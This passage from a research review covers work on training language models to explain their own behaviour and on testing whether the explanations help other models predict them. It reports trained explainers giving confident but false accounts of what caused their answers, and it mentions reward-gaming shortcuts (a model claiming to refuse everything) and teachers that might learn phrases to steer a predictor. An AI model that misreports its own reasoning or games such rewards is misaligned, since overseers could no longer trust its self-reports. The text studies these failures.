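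Pres and colleagues had to prevent trivial solutions. Without precautions, the model often drifted towards saying that it follows the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. A model that claims to refuse everything and then does so would also get a perfect score. They added a detailed template for the rules, a reward for engaging with requests and continued training on ordinary instructions. The method still worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which refused so rarely that the training data contained almost no examples of where its limits were.

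### Trained explanations that mislead strong predictors

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the cause is not known in advance. An investigating model found an unexpected behaviour, ran 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt and wrote a report on the cause. In the report on the misread programming function, for example, the model attributed the error to parameter names that suggest limits, noting that "upper" and "lower" still produced it 57 percent of the time.

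The models were then trained to give these reports as answers to questions about why they had behaved as they did. Qwen3-8B trained on 21,780 reports written by Claude Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B trained on 33,922 from its own investigations of itself. The training used no predictor, so it didn't reward useful explanations or penalize misleading ones.

Five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether edits would change the behaviour in new conversations. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of them, while those from the trained models helped the weak predictors and made the strong ones worse.

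Karvonen and colleagues think the trained models had learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Their test with planted cues supports this. Each cue was either the user's opinion on a moral dispute or a hint on an exam question. They asked each model why it had given its answer, both when the cue had decided the answer and when the model would have given the same answer without it. The table gives the percentage of explanations that credited the cue.

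| Model | Opinion decided the answer | Opinion made no difference | Hint decided the answer | Hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61 | 31 | 70 | 29 |

Training taught Qwen3-8B to name a cause but not to tell whether that cause was the right one. The larger model partly learned to tell, but it still named the cue as the cause in about 30 percent of the cases where the cue had made no difference.

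The same explanations can help a weak predictor and harm a strong one. Suppose explanations point to the right prediction 65 percent of the time and predictors always follow them. A weak predictor that is right 58 percent of the time on its own gains 7 points, and a strong one that is right 75 percent of the time loses 10. Real predictors don't follow explanations blindly, but a plausible mistake can still harm a strong predictor more, because it is more often right on its own. A good explanation also helps it less, because it can already work out much of the answer from the conversation.

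Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predict all 18 of their teachers, even though the explanations hadn't been trained for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in results comes from the tasks. The teachers in the first study explained classifications of tabular records, while their own explained unusual behaviour or mistakes in open-ended conversations. Their test was also hard to pass by common sense, because the investigator had thought even the edits that changed nothing were promising enough to try. In both studies, explanations helped stronger predictors less.

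The models learned much more from the same investigations when the task was narrower. When Qwen3-8B only had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour, it answered yes for every moral dispute before training. After training, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the user's opinion had decided the answer and in 9 percent of the others. It could judge a proposed cause but could not reliably find the cause itself.

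Training an explainer not to give false causes might help. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains a reward model, which scores other models' responses. The explainer proposes many qualities that might explain why one response scored higher than another. The researchers add each quality to the worse response, remove it from the better one, and check whether the scores move as predicted. The explainer learns from these checks, so a confident but false reason counts against it.

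### Explanations of a model that keeps changing

Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so explanations that were accurate at the start may be out of date by the end. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the explanations change along with the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?", using answers that were correct for the model as it was before this training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had used a similar task with hints on exam questions. Guo and colleagues added moral disputes told in the first or third person, and requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's supposed role.

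A penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some drift remained. Where the behaviour had changed, the explanation matched the current model 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for moral disputes and 63 percent for refusals, even though the original model had supplied the training answers. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations described the original model better than the current one.

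The researchers also copied the model's internal activity on one question into its processing of another. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests the explanations draw on some of the same computation that produces the answers.

When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some training explanations wrong, the effect survived if at least 70 percent agreed with the model's current behaviour, but collapsed at 60 percent. Yet it survived when all the training explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53 percent of cases. These results are hard to reconcile unless consistent errors from another model do less damage than random ones. Training on Llama's explanations did reduce the share of correct self-explanations from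 88 to 69 percent.

The explanations also reflected behaviour that the model learned later. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without any explanations. It then explained its answers correctly 90.5 percent of the time on those questions and 79.8 percent of the time on new nonsense questions. This would help a student that learns from a model's explanations, since explanations of an earlier version could teach it to predict the wrong model. But these explanations answer one fixed question about one known cue, and each model was trained on only one kind of cue. The teacher is in effect predicting itself, and nobody measured whether its explanations help anyone else predict it.

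### Agents that write, apply and revise explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, improves explanations without training any weights. In his system, RashomonLLM, the same language model plays three roles:

1. The explanation agent reads labelled records, for instance of bank customers who did or didn't leave, and writes a list of rules.
2. The prediction agent uses the rules to predict the outcome for each record.
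3. The reflection agent reads the prediction agent's mistakes and revises the rules and the prompt that produced them.

The cycle repeats until the errors stop falling. Several runs use differently worded prompts, and each hides a random fifth of the features at every step. Together they produce about 50 sets of rules, and a final step keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the sets.

The table shows what each part contributes when the model is GPT-4o. The last column gives the typical error, in months, in predicting how long transplant patients survive without complications.

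| Version | Bank customers, accuracy | Transplant patients, error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% | 19.8 |
| Prediction without explanations | 90.3% | 21.3 |
| Repeated cycle, no reflection | 83.8% | 26.4 |
| One pass, no revision | 73.6% | 38.4 |

An explanation written in a single pass made the predictions far worse than no explanation, while the revised ones improved them slightly. The revised explanations were also better by a measure that doesn't involve a reader. Removing a feature ranked highly in these explanations reduced a reference model's performance on the bank data by 0.039, compared with 0.023 for GPT-4o's single-prompt explanations.

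These agents predict what customers and patients did, so the results measure correctness, not simulation accuracy. One small experiment is closer to simulation because its target is a credit score computed with a known formula. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation and 0.81 with the exact formula. GPT-4 improved similarly when Mills and colleagues gave it their teacher's rule. An explanation with 10 percent noise in the feature importances still reduced GPT-4o's error to 3.36, so an explanation with slightly wrong weights can be useful. But an explanation that names the wrong cause can do harm, as in the work of Karvonen and colleagues.

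### Why this is not yet teaching

None of these experiments trains a student on explained examples and then tests it on new inputs without explanations. Hase and Potts turned a single-explanation test into a reward, and Karvonen and colleagues used such a test for evaluation. Guo and colleagues had no separate predictor. The rules in Self-CTRL and RashomonLLM come closer to teaching, because one explanation must apply to many new inputs and so cannot just reveal the answer to a particular one, but the predictor is still given the rules when it predicts.

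Hong and Roth trained a student on a language model's rationales and tested it without them, but they obtained the rationales by prompting and did not optimise them for the student's learning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* optimised worked solutions to help a student learn, but scored the student on correct answers rather than on predicting a model. Of the experiments described here, only scaffold-maximising training both optimised explanations of a model for a student's learning and tested the student without them, and its explanations were attributions.

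The difference affects both the size of the gains and what the rewards encourage. The 35-point gain that Hase and Potts report might shrink considerably if measured as a teaching gain, because a student that had studied hundreds of the teacher's answers could discover on its own that the teacher follows professors' opinions. An explanation that is useful only in combination with others also earns no reward.

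The predictor's weights stay fixed, so it cannot develop a private code with the teacher, as Treviso and Martins' student could. The teacher might still learn phrases that steer only that predictor. Testing with a different model guards against this. Self-CTRL passed such a test, in which Gemini made the predictions after a jury of Llama models had supplied the reward during training.

People may not respond to explanations as the machine predictors do. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning (2026)* addresses this by training a simulator on a large set of human decisions, then rewarding explanations that lead the simulator to decide well. In a randomised experiment, people who read these explanations reached 63.7 percent accuracy on a detection task, 8 to 12 percent better than with explanations from other methods. But because the training rewarded good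 decisions, the explanations may help people decide without revealing anything about how the model behaves.

The missing experiment would need little beyond what Hase and Potts already have. One student would train on gpt-oss-120b's answers alone, a second on the same answers with the model's original reasoning, and a third on the same answers with reasoning rewritten to help a predictor. All three would then predict the model's answers to new questions without any reasoning. The answers need to be the same for all three students because, if the model itself had become easier to predict, its explanations would look better than they are.
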